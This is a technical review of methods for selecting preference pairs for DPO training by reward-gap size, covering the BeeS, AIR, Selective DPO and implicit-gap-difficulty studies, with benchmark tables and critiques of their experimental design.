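The selection method, called BeeS in the revised paper, uses both kinds of gap. The explicit gap comes from an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The chosen and rejected labels come from the dataset, so the gap is negative whenever Skywork scores the rejected response higher. A best-versus-worst pair can't have a negative gap under the reward model used to build it.

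Implicit gaps are all zero before training, so Deng and colleagues first train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and compare its probabilities with those of the original model. They use the resulting gaps to select pairs for larger models too. They justify this by noting that implicit gaps from models with one and three billion parameters correlate strongly, although both models are from the Llama family.

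BeeS first rescales each gap m to a number between 0 and 1:

p = (m − L) / (U − L).

The lower bound L is −2, and the upper bound U is high enough that few pairs lie above it. Gaps outside the bounds count as 0 or 1. BeeS then multiplies the two numbers and renormalises:

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

This is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence, starting from even odds, so the odds multiply. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Their product is 6 to 1, so P is 0.86, higher than either p₁ or p₂. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. Their product is 1 to 1, so P is 0.5. The developer ranks all pairs by P and trains on the highest-ranked ones.

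Deng and colleagues describe multiplication as the strict option, in which a low gap by either measure should give a pair low priority. The formula is less strict than that when one value is close to 0 or 1. A pair with values of 0.99 and 0.2 scores 0.96, which ranks it above the pair with 0.8 and 0.6.

The rescaled numbers also aren't calibrated probabilities that a label is correct, though they can still rank pairs usefully. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0 means a probability of 0.5. If U were 8, BeeS would turn a gap of 0 into 0.2, and a pair would need a gap of 3 to reach 0.5.

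Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the explicit and implicit gaps. Some pairs with high implicit gaps had strongly negative explicit ones. They treat this as a reason to combine the two, and the lack of correlation does fit the formula's assumption that the gaps are independent. But two accurate measures of the same preference should correlate, so at least one of them is probably measuring something else on much of the data.

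### Two thousand pairs from three datasets

In their most informative experiment, Deng and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs at a time from three existing datasets. TL;DR, which consists of summaries of Reddit posts, has 92,858 training pairs; HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, has 86,372; and UltraFeedback, used with its original answers, has 61,135. For each kind of gap, they dropped extreme outliers and took the pairs with the most positive gaps, the pairs with the most negative gaps, or a random sample of pairs with gaps between −1 and +1. They trained a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on each selection for two epochs.

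For TL;DR and HH, GPT-4 compared the model's answers on 400 test prompts with the chosen responses in the dataset. For UltraFeedback, it judged the model's answers on the original AlpacaEval, which has the same 805 questions as AlpacaEval 2. The original compares them with answers from text-davinci-003, an older and weaker OpenAI model, so the win rates in the UltraFeedback column are much higher than those on AlpacaEval 2. All figures are percentages.

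| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 34.00 | 70.25 | 61.49 |
| Random 2,000 | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Explicit gap, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Explicit gap, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Explicit gap, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit gap, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit gap, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
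| Implicit gap, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

On UltraFeedback, the selections ranked in the same order under both gaps. Pairs with the most positive gaps gave the best results, followed by random pairs and then near-ties, while pairs with the most negative gaps left the model far worse than before DPO. Pairs with large explicit gaps beat random pairs by eight points, about five times the sampling error expected from 805 questions. Deng and colleagues trained each model only once, because they considered such experiments costly and fairly robust, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The full dataset gave no better results than 2,000 random pairs, which suggests that the amount of data didn't limit the model.

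By either measure, near-ties still raised the win rate above its starting value on all three datasets, though always by less than random pairs did. But near-ties in this experiment are often mislabelled. If Skywork's scores were on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap between −1 and +1 would mean that the label had a 27 to 73 percent chance of being right. These pairs therefore differ from near-ties whose labels are known to be correct.

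The pairs with the most negative gaps give the clearest evidence that wrong labels do harm. The training loss fell about as quickly on them as on the most positive pairs, but stayed high on near-ties. A model evidently learns a backwards preference as easily as a correct one, so a falling loss does not show that the data is good. This also means that a rule based on the absolute size of the gap could mix the best pairs in a labelled dataset with the worst.

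The three regions leave out the pairs in between, which limits the conclusion about large gaps. A model trained on pairs with moderately positive gaps might have done as well as one trained on pairs with the largest gaps. Most of the benefit might come from avoiding wrong labels, in which case any clearly positive gap would be enough. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a milder filter that removes a pair only if the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. Deng and colleagues did not train on a random 2,000 of the pairs that pass such a filter, which would have been a useful comparison.

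They also tested a third measure, based on how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. By this measure, near-ties reached 90.00 percent on HH and 83.60 percent on UltraFeedback, both at least as good as random choice. On TL;DR they reached 41.25 percent, slightly worse than random. Pairs that are close by one measure can be far apart by another, so the poor results for near-ties in the table apply to gaps in reward, not to every kind of similarity between responses.

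### Where each gap failed

Selecting pairs with large explicit gaps gave 82.25 percent on HH, compared with 84.25 percent for random selection. With 400 test prompts, the sampling error of such a difference is about 2.6 points, so the result doesn't show that selecting large gaps did harm, but there is no sign of the benefit seen on the other two datasets.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model. Skywork performed very well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but they argue that HH contains preferences unlike those Skywork learned from. A reward model in that position will still produce some wide gaps, but their width is a poor guide to whether people would agree.

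The other results on HH support part of this explanation. Training on the pairs with the most negative explicit gaps, where Skywork's scores most strongly contradicted the dataset's labels, left the win rate at 69.75 percent, almost exactly where it started. If Skywork had been good at spotting wrong labels, this should have made the model much worse, as it did on UltraFeedback. Ranking by the implicit gap did find harmful pairs in HH, and training on them cut the win rate to 32.00 percent. Skywork had therefore failed to identify harmful pairs that were in the dataset.

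It is less certain that unfamiliar data is the cause. HH combines two aims that can conflict, helpfulness and harmlessness, and Skywork's scores may weight them differently than the people who labelled the data did. Deng and colleagues did not test this. Either way, a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model's gaps are useful on a particular dataset. A simple check is to train on the pairs with the most negative gaps. If the policy doesn't get worse, the gaps carry little information about the labels.

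The implicit gap failed more badly on TL;DR. The pairs with the most positive gaps gave 30.75 percent, compared with 46.50 for random pairs and 34.00 before DPO. Unfamiliar data can't easily explain this, because the small model behind the implicit gap had trained on 2,000 pairs from TL;DR. Length may be the reason. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so longer summaries can produce larger gaps, but GPT-4's instructions called for precise and concise summaries. Deng and colleagues don't report how long the selected summaries were.

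BeeS reached 83.25 percent on TL;DR, while its two gaps used alone reached 66.25 and 30.75. This is the combined score's largest advantage on any dataset, and the paper explains it only in general terms: BeeS gives low priority to a pair if either gap is small. The first version of the paper also reports results for adding the two gaps instead of multiplying them. Adding gave 63.75 percent on TL;DR and 91.55 on UltraFeedback, where multiplying gave a slightly lower 90.68 in that version. The evidence for multiplying in these tests therefore comes largely from one dataset and one training run.

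### Three rounds with a quarter of the pairs

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues applied the selection to iterative DPO, in which the policy answers prompts and trains on the resulting pairs, and the updated policy then answers more prompts. Each of three rounds used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts with five responses per prompt, and the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed the pair. The standard run trained on all 20,000 pairs, while the other used only the 5,000 that BeeS ranked highest.

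These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Round | Length-controlled, all pairs | Length-controlled, BeeS | Raw, all pairs | Raw, BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.51 | 42.20 | 43.90 | 45.74 |
| 2 | 42.51 | 46.40 | 49.23 | 50.60 |
| 3 | 44.51 | 48.49 | 53.12 | 54.99 |

After three rounds, the filtered run led by 4.0 points on the length-controlled measure and by 1.9 on the raw one. The paper's introduction swaps the two labels and reports 54.99 percent as the length-controlled figure. The correct figure is 48.49 percent, so comparing the swapped number with other studies would overstate the method's result by 6.5 points.

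The raw lead is small enough to be sampling error. The length-controlled lead is more convincing because it was nearly as large after the second round. The rounds aren't independent, though, since each model continues from the previous one. The filtered model's answers were also about 3 percent shorter at the end.

Deng and colleagues did not compare the filtered run with a run on 5,000 random pairs. The filtered run took a quarter as many training steps in each round, and the standard run may have trained too long on similar material. They describe the new pairs as highly redundant. In their experiment on UltraFeedback's original answers, 2,000 random pairs did as well as the full dataset, so random selection could plausibly account for some of the gain.

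*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) includes this kind of control. It compares random pairs with pairs chosen for their large absolute implicit gap, using the same number of labels for each in every iteration. Selecting by absolute value is less risky there because a judge labels the pairs only after they are selected.

Training on a quarter of the pairs also saves less than three quarters of the computation, because the policy still has to write five responses to every prompt and the reward model has to score them. In each round, writing took about 1.5 hours and scoring about two. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on all of UltraFeedback for two epochs took about nine hours. At that rate, one pass over 20,000 pairs would take about 1.5 hours, and one over 5,000 would take under half an hour. Selection would then save a little over one hour of a round that takes about five.

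### Choosing prompts by their gaps

UltraFeedback has 61,135 pairs, about one per prompt, so when Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest gaps, they keep some prompts and drop others. They never compare different pairs of responses to the same prompt. In the iterative experiment, every pair already had the largest gap that its five responses allowed. Deng and colleagues say that such pairs can still be ambiguous if the prompt has one obvious answer, or if it is too hard for any of the model's attempts to be good. BeeS removes many of these prompts.

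The results therefore favour large gaps over near-ties when selecting from existing pairs. They don't show that using the pair with the largest gap for each prompt is best, so they don't conflict with Xiao and colleagues' findings.

Other evidence also supports selecting pairs with large gaps from a fixed dataset. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores are correct by definition. Pairs with larger gaps trained better models, most clearly when the starting model was small, and training on the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat training on the full dataset. The advantage remained when they added noise to the reward estimates. If the oracle also decided which response was chosen, no label was wrong in the noise-free case, so large gaps must help for some reason besides the one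 Deng and colleagues give, probably because the two responses contrast more clearly.

Other results suggest that the largest implicit gaps may be too large. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the influence of each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which is how closely a training step on that pair matches the step that would improve the model on 3,000 validation pairs. They divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO on each third with two models of about one billion parameters or less. Training on the least influential third made the model worse at telling chosen from rejected responses in a separate test set. Training on the most influential third lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, which is a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third improved the model steadily.

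Influence rose with the implicit gap (the correlation was about 0.67 in one of the models), so a rule that takes the largest implicit gaps would tend to select pairs from the third on which the models overfitted. But Zhang and colleagues' models had already trained on these pairs for one to five epochs, so some of the large gaps may have reflected memorisation, and more training on memorised pairs would lead to overfitting. Deng and colleagues computed their gaps with a model that had seen only 2,000 pairs. They also judged the trained models by their written answers, whereas this test measured loss on 300 held-out pairs.

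Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair that helps one model may harm another, so pairs selected once, using a small model's implicit gaps, may not suit other models. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, however, pairs selected with the three-billion-parameter Llama also improved larger Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

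## Moderate gaps in judge scores: the AIR study

Xiao et al. and Deng et al. took their explicit gaps from reward models, which score on a continuous scale. *AIR* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) used a general chat model to grade each response with a whole number from 0 to 9, so its gaps are whole numbers. It recommends a gap of 2 or 3 points and a chosen response that scores at least 8.

### Grading responses from 0 to 9

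The policy was Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. The prompts in the main experiments came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. He and colleagues gathered eight responses to each prompt, four from the policy and four from a pool of 16 other models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct graded each response separately, without scoring guidelines. Each experiment used 30,000 pairs and one epoch of DPO with β = 0.1.

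The AIR study tested the trained models on six benchmarks. These were AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench (80 conversations that GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10), WildBench (1,024 difficult requests from real users, also scored by GPT-4o), and two sets of tasks with checkable answers, LiveBench and the Eurus suite. To average the results, the study put every benchmark on a 100-point scale.

The AIR study also tested a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters as the judge. It scores 94.3 on RewardBench, against 84.0 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the policy trained on pairs graded by Llama was 1.4 points better on average. Deng and colleagues had similar trouble with a smaller Skywork model on the HH dataset.

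### One point, two or three, four or more

In their main test of gap size, He and colleagues built three datasets of equal size. The pairs had a gap of 1 in the first, 2 or 3 in the second, and 4 or more in the third. The table gives the differences they report, in points, and those from two other experiments on chosen scores and prompts.

| Comparison | Six-benchmark average | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
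|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2–3 over gap of 1 | +1.29 | +3.35 | +0.2 |
| Gap of 2–3 over gap of 4 or more | +5.42 | +7.42 | +11.8 |
| Chosen score of 8–9 over 6 or less | +9.35 | +9.22 | +17.1 |
| Low-variance prompts over higher-variance ones | – | +3.7 | +4.6 |

The moderate gap scored highest, but it beat a gap of 1 only slightly on average and by almost nothing on Arena-Hard. A gap of 1 beat a gap of 4 or more by about 4 points on average and by 11.6 on Arena-Hard (the second row minus the first). The experiment is therefore much better evidence against wide gaps than against narrow ones.

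That order is unusual. *A Systematic Examination* (Kim et al., 2025) found that high-contrast pairs generally beat low-contrast ones on instruction-following tasks, and that combining the two often worked best. Deng and colleagues also got their worst results from near-ties, apart from pairs whose labels the reward model contradicted.

Part of the explanation may be that a gap of 1 on a whole-number scale isn't always a near-tie. If the judge rounds scores to the nearest point, two responses worth 7.4 and 7.6 receive a 7 and an 8, and so do two worth 6.6 and 8.4. The real difference can be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 2 points, so the narrow group probably contains many pairs with a clear winner.

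AIR and Xiao and colleagues both recommend a moderate gap, but their recommended gaps differ considerably when measured in standard deviations. AIR classes a prompt's scores as low-variance if the variance is at most 1.5 and high-variance if it exceeds 3, limits that correspond to standard deviations of about 1.2 and 1.7 points. For a prompt between these limits, a gap of 2 or 3 points is roughly 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, which is at most about what best-versus-worst pairing produces with five samples. Xiao and colleagues' favoured gap of four standard deviations would be about 5 to 7 points here, which falls within the group that did worst in AIR.

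### Which response must score at least 8

The advice on scores is compatible with the advice on gaps because, in the experiment, the threshold of 8 applies only to the chosen response. He and colleagues give a 9 against a 7 as an example of a good pair. Their introduction suggests a stricter rule, since it says that high scores ensure the quality of both responses. If both had to score 8 or more on a scale that stops at 9, the gap could never exceed 1.

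With the threshold on the chosen response, the two rules allow four combinations: 9 against 7, 9 against 6, 8 against 6 and 8 against 5. The rejected response is usually decent too. In guidelines written for a different grading prompt, a 6 or 7 means a strong response with minor room for improvement, and a 4 or 5 means an adequate one with notable gaps.

To test the threshold, He and colleagues compared pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9, exactly 7, or 6 and below, while keeping the distribution of gaps the same. The top group beat the bottom one by 9.35 points on average, a larger difference than any they found between gap sizes. But because the gaps were held fixed, the groups with higher-scoring chosen responses also had higher-scoring rejected ones, so the test can't separate their effects.

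High-scoring pairs are probably useful only when there is a real gap between the two responses' scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested UltraFeedback pairs with identical scores for both responses. Llama-3-8B-Base reached a length-controlled win rate of 2.68 percent after training on 2,000 high-scoring pairs and 2.88 percent after training on 2,000 low-scoring ones. Mistral-7B-Base reached 4.20 and 3.27 percent, respectively. When the scores are equal, the choice of preferred response is arbitrary, so DPO doesn't consistently train the model towards better answers, however good both responses are.

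The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used a similar pair of rules for its helpfulness data. It required the chosen response to score above 6 and the gap to be at least 2, but it paired the best response with the worst and set no upper limit on the gap.

### What else changes when the gap widens

He and colleagues kept the number of pairs equal across gap sizes, which matters because gaps of 0 and 1 were the most common in their data and wider gaps were increasingly rare. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment without this control, using Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method related to DPO. As the required gap rose from 1 to 5 points, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.60 and 38.99 percent, peaking at a gap of 3. The loss of data may have hidden a benefit of wider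 gaps, but the win rate did not fall steeply as performance did in AIR.

He and colleagues don't report holding the quality of the chosen responses equal across gap sizes, although they did hold the gaps equal when they varied the chosen score. In a pair with a gap of 4 or more, the chosen response can score anywhere from 4 to 9. The rejected response can score at most 5, compared with 8 in a pair with a gap of 1.

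The source of the rejected responses probably changed as well. Fifteen of the 17 models had average scores between 6.1 and 7.1, but Phi-3-mini averaged 3.59 and the smallest Qwen2 model 5.45. These two models, especially Phi-3-mini, probably wrote many of the rejected responses in the wide-gap group. The policy could then reduce its loss by learning to recognise another model's typical faults, which would do little to improve its own answers. Consistent with this, performance fell sharply in a separate experiment where all the rejected responses came from other models and all the chosen ones came from the policy.

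*Apertus 1.5* (2026) shows how much a mixed pool of models can affect the gap. Its developers used models of very unequal ability, scored their responses from 1 to 5, and paired the best with the worst. Of the 245,898 rejected responses, 96.7 percent scored below 2, while 86.5 percent of the chosen ones scored at least 4.9. The average gap was 3.77 out of a possible 4. When models differ this much in ability, a wide gap may mostly indicate which model wrote which response.

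He and colleagues explain that moderate gaps work better because a gap of 1 gives noisy labels, while a gap of 4 or more makes the task too easy and leads to overfitting. They also say that moderate gaps balance clear preferences with coverage of the data. These are reasonable guesses, but the experiment doesn't test them.

Datasets with the same number of pairs can cover different numbers of prompts. If one of a prompt's eight responses is terrible, that prompt can supply up to seven wide-gap pairs, all with the same rejected response. The wide-gap dataset might therefore cover far fewer prompts than the others, but He and colleagues don't report how many prompts each dataset contains.

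The evidence on noise is mixed. In another experiment, AIR graded every response five times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the grades. Averaging should cancel some of the judge's random errors, but the resulting policy was 1.9 points worse than the one trained on single grades at temperature 0. This counts a little against noise as the main problem. But averages can be fractions, so two responses that would have tied may end up 0.2 points apart and add a near-tie to the training data.

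He and colleagues don't compare training and test losses across gap sizes, which would test for overfitting. The wide-gap pairs may instead have lost their weight in the DPO gradient early in training, as easily separated pairs do at β = 0.1.

### Prompts whose responses score alike

The AIR study also selected prompts by how much their responses varied in score. It sampled five responses per prompt from different models and compared prompts with a variance of at most 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, and above 3. Training on the low-variance prompts produced the best policy, which led by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. These prompts also did 2.2 points better on average than prompts that two language models had rated as top quality.

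At first sight, this contradicts the advice to avoid narrow gaps, because responses with similar scores can't be far apart. But low variance still leaves room for a gap of 3. Let R be the difference between the best and the worst of the five scores. For a given R, the variance is smallest when the other three scores lie exactly halfway between the extremes, and largest when two scores sit at one end and three at the other. This gives

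R²/10 ≤ variance ≤ 0.24R².

A variance of at most 1.5 therefore requires R² ≤ 15, and since the scores are whole numbers, R can be at most 3. A variance above 3 requires R² > 12.5, so R must be at least 4. Every high-variance prompt thus has two responses, among its five, whose scores differ by 4 or more, and no low-variance prompt does.

Selecting low-variance prompts thus removes most of the wide gaps that did badly in the first experiment, so the two experiments partly measure the same thing. A prompt whose responses score 9, 8, 7, 7 and 6 has a variance of 1.04, which counts as low. It still offers four pairs that satisfy the recommended rules: the 9 with either 7, the 9 with the 6, and the 8 with the 6. The 9 and the 6 are also the best and worst responses, so a gap that is moderate on the judge's scale can be the widest available for its prompt.

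He and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that low-variance prompts force the policy to learn subtle distinctions, whereas high-variance prompts let it rely on obvious errors. The filter does seem to do more than remove wide gaps, because it added another 1.07 points in their final dataset, where every gap was already supposed to be 2 or 3.

The gap may matter relative to the spread of scores for its prompt. A gap of 3 points is 1.7 standard deviations on a prompt with a variance of 3, but 2.9 on the prompt with scores of 9, 8, 7, 7 and 6. If the gap is fixed in points, choosing low-variance prompts makes it larger in standard deviations. This explanation would bring the result closer to Xiao and colleagues' finding, but He and colleagues did not vary the relative gap separately.

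### A second judge and the final 14,000 pairs

He and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, keeping all other settings the same. Moderate gaps and high chosen scores again gave the best results, as did low-variance prompts, except on the Eurus suite. The advantage of moderate gaps therefore doesn't depend on one judge's grading. However, they trained the same policy, so the repeat doesn't show whether other models would benefit. They also tried UltraFeedback prompts in place of ShareGPT ones, but the results they report for that check cover ways of grading responses, not gap sizes.

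Finally, they added their recommendations one at a time, using 14,000 pairs at each step. The averages below cover five benchmarks, without AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Responses graded two at a time | 40.37 | – |
| Responses graded separately | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Gap of 2 or 3 | 42.60 | +0.45 |
| Higher chosen scores | 43.96 | +1.36 |
| On-policy and off-policy responses mixed | 44.61 | +0.65 |
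| Low-variance prompts | 45.68 | +1.07 |

The gap rule added the least of the five changes. He and colleagues attribute 2.46 points of the 5.31-point total gain to better response pairs, but that figure combines the effects of the gap, the chosen score and the mixing of sources. The gap alone accounts for less than a tenth of the total gain. They also report a gain of 1.6 points from higher chosen scores, but the scores in their table give 1.36.

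Even the 0.45-point gain in the average is uncertain. With the gap rule, MT-Bench rose from 6.83 to 7.00 and LiveBench from 24.4 to 25.9, but WildBench fell from 26.47 to 25.80 and the Eurus suite from 57.79 to 57.48. Arena-Hard stayed at 33.8. About three quarters of the net improvement comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations and whose rise counts as 1.7 points on the 100-point scale.

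The small gain is consistent with the first experiment, in which pairs with wide gaps did much worse. The dataset presumably contained few gaps of 4 or more before the gap rule was applied, because such gaps were rare among the graded responses. Restricting it to gaps of 2 or 3 mostly meant replacing pairs that had a gap of 1, which had trailed by only 1.29 points. The rule would probably add about a point at best for a developer whose pairs already have mostly narrow gaps. It could add much more for one who pairs the best response with the worst from a pool of very unequal models.

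## Pairs the model finds hard: two studies with opposite advice

An external judge may see a clear difference between two responses that the policy can't tell apart. Two studies use the implicit reward gap to measure how hard a pair is for the policy, and they give opposite advice. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends removing the hardest pairs, which made up half of the dataset in its main experiment. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends training on only the hardest tenth.

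### Learned steps and validation loss

Gao and colleagues first checked whether the same pairs are hard in every training run. They held out 300 UltraFeedback pairs, ran DPO on other pairs, and tracked the implicit gap of each held-out pair during training. A pair's learned step is the earliest step after which its implicit gap stays above 0.4. At that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chosen response a 60 percent chance of winning. The pairs passed this threshold in much the same order across ten runs for each of four models, even though the runs used different samples of the training data.

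Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues therefore use validation loss, the standard DPO loss on a pair that the model hasn't trained on. They split the dataset into random halves, train one copy of the starting model on each half, and use each copy to score the half it hasn't seen. They do this for three different splits, which produces six copies, and average the three losses for each pair. They call the copies reference models, but unlike the frozen reference model in the DPO loss, these have had preference training. In each of the four models, the correlation between average validation loss and average learned step was 0.92 or 0.93.

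Selective DPO ranks the pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest ones, and trains on them from easiest to hardest. The ranking requires training six copies of the model on half the data each, which adds the equivalent of three full passes over the data before the final run. A smaller model can do the ranking with less compute, but a seven-billion-parameter model gained slightly less from a three-billion-parameter model's ranking than from its own.

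### Gains from dropping the hard half

For their main comparison, Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all already fine-tuned on conversations but without preference training. They used β = 0.01 and trained on UltraFeedback's original answers and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller dataset with cleaner labels. They presented the data in three ways: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easiest to hardest, and only the easiest pairs (50 percent of UltraFeedback or 60 percent of Argilla) in random order.

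On both datasets, all four models did better when trained on the easy pairs alone than on all the pairs in random order. When the models were trained on the pairs from easy to hard, their win rates dropped after they reached the hard ones. The easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving the hard pairs out. The reward model ArmoRM judged these comparisons on AlpacaEval 2's prompts.

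For two of the models, Gao and colleagues also report standard benchmark results after training on UltraFeedback. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
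| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues claim that Selective DPO improves AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9–16 percent. These are percentage points of raw win rate, 9.8 for Llama-3-8B and 16.4 for Mistral-7B. The length-controlled gains are smaller, at 6.7 and 12.0 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. With Gemma and Qwen, Selective DPO had higher raw win rates than SimPO and another DPO variant called WPO, but similar length-controlled win rates.

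The DPO figures in the table come from Meng and colleagues' paper, so part of the gain could reflect differences between the two teams' training runs. Gao and colleagues also decided to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing results on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, though with ArmoRM as the judge. Their comparison with randomly ordered data doesn't mix two teams' runs, because they ran both sides themselves and tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO. In that comparison, the hard UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 percent on average, apparently also in percentage points.

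Dropping the hard pairs lowered scores in mathematics. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 40.7 percent before preference training, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues explain that many of the discarded pairs involve mathematics, and that Mistral often gave the right answer in a conversational style that broke the test's format. When they kept 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50, Mistral's score rose to 28.6.

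### Model size and the best share of the data

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. If so, a larger model should benefit from a larger share of the data. They tested this on the Argilla dataset with Qwen-2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, presenting the pairs from easy to hard. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the win rates from ten runs and took its peak as the best share. The best share was 64 percent for the smallest model, 71 percent for the middle one and 81 percent for the largest.

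ArmoRM was the judge here too, and because a parabola is symmetric, the fitted curve can have a peak where the data have none. Suppose the win rate follows 1 − e⁻⁸ˣ, where x is the share of the data the model has seen. This curve rises quickly, levels off and never falls, yet the best-fitting parabola between 0 and 100 percent peaks at 67 percent. If the curve rises half as fast, as 1 − e⁻⁴ˣ, the peak moves to 78 percent. A shift like the one from 64 to 81 percent could therefore occur just because the larger model learned more slowly. The decline is probably real, since Gao and colleagues saw one on the same dataset with all four models in their main comparison, but the exact positions of the peaks deserve little weight.

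The pairs come in a fixed order, so a model that has seen more of them has also trained for longer. The largest model may need more steps to reach its best result, however difficult the pairs are. Training models of each size on the pairs in random order would separate the two explanations, but Gao and colleagues describe only sorted runs for this experiment. A test with Mistral-7B somewhat supports their view, because neither raising nor lowering the learning rate prevented or delayed the drop.

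### Wrong labels among the hardest pairs

Many of the hardest pairs could also be hard because their labels are wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40 percent of the Argilla pairs and trained Mistral-7B on them. Performance still dropped, and they conclude that label noise isn't the primary cause.

The test rules out less than that, because flipping a whole group of labels corrects the wrong ones but makes the right ones wrong. If 30 percent of the labels were wrong at first, 70 percent would be wrong afterwards. Flipping reduces errors only if more than half of the labels were wrong. The result is therefore compatible with errors in almost half of the hardest 40 percent of pairs, or nearly a fifth of the dataset.

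In another experiment, they reversed only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong, then ran ordinary DPO. The raw win rate rose from 12.5 to 13.1 percent for Mistral-7B and from 15.5 to 15.9 percent for Llama-3-8B. This is better evidence that wrong labels explain little of the harm, if ArmoRM can identify them. However, ArmoRM's explicit reward gaps were only weakly related to validation loss. Hard pairs tended to have more negative gaps than easy ones, but the two distributions overlapped heavily, so the flipped pairs may differ from those that Selective DPO removes.

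Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that mislabelling helps explain why the hardest pairs are hard. In the three easiest Argilla pairs, the chosen response is plain and the rejected one is full of giggling and exclamations. In one of the three hardest, the prompt asks only for punctuation. The chosen response adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, while the rejected one is just the punctuated sentence. A model that has learned from most of the data to prefer plain answers will strongly favour the rejected response. Gao and colleagues describe the most difficult pairs as probably mislabelled, unusual in style or conceptually complex.

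Pairs around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to fall, seem to be labeled correctly, but their tasks require long arithmetic or a translation from Japanese into Filipino. The capacity explanation is more plausible for these pairs than for the punctuation example.

It also fits poorly with the training curves of Deng and colleagues. Their model learned the pairs with the most negative gaps about as fast as those with the most positive gaps, so the negative-gap pairs can't have been beyond its capacity. They may be hard only for a model that has learned the opposite preference from the rest of the dataset.

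### Training on the tenth with the lowest gaps

Qi and colleagues start from the idea that a model learns most from pairs it is unsure about. They calculate implicit gaps with an existing Llama-3-8B model that has been through several rounds of DPO, using its checkpoint from before preference training as the reference model. They rank all pairs by this gap, keep the lowest 10 percent, and train a different model on them. The ranking takes four forward passes per pair and no training, so it needs much less compute than Selective DPO's.

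Qi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. SHP contains 385,000 pairs with human labels. Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000) have synthetic labels. For DPO, they trained the same eight-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model that He and colleagues used in AIR. They compared their selection with the full dataset, a random tenth, and tenths chosen by three other methods. They adapted two of these methods from instruction tuning: ZIP, which favours text that is hard to compress, and DiverseEvol, which favours examples unlike those already selected. The third was Selective DPO.

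The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge. The policy started at 2.57.

| Dataset | Lowest gaps | Random | ZIP | DiverseEvol | Selective DPO | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.22 | 16.98 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.74 | 17.75 | 17.46 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 17.83 | 17.20 | 16.69 | 18.44 |
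| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.34 | 17.52 | 18.09 | 18.74 |

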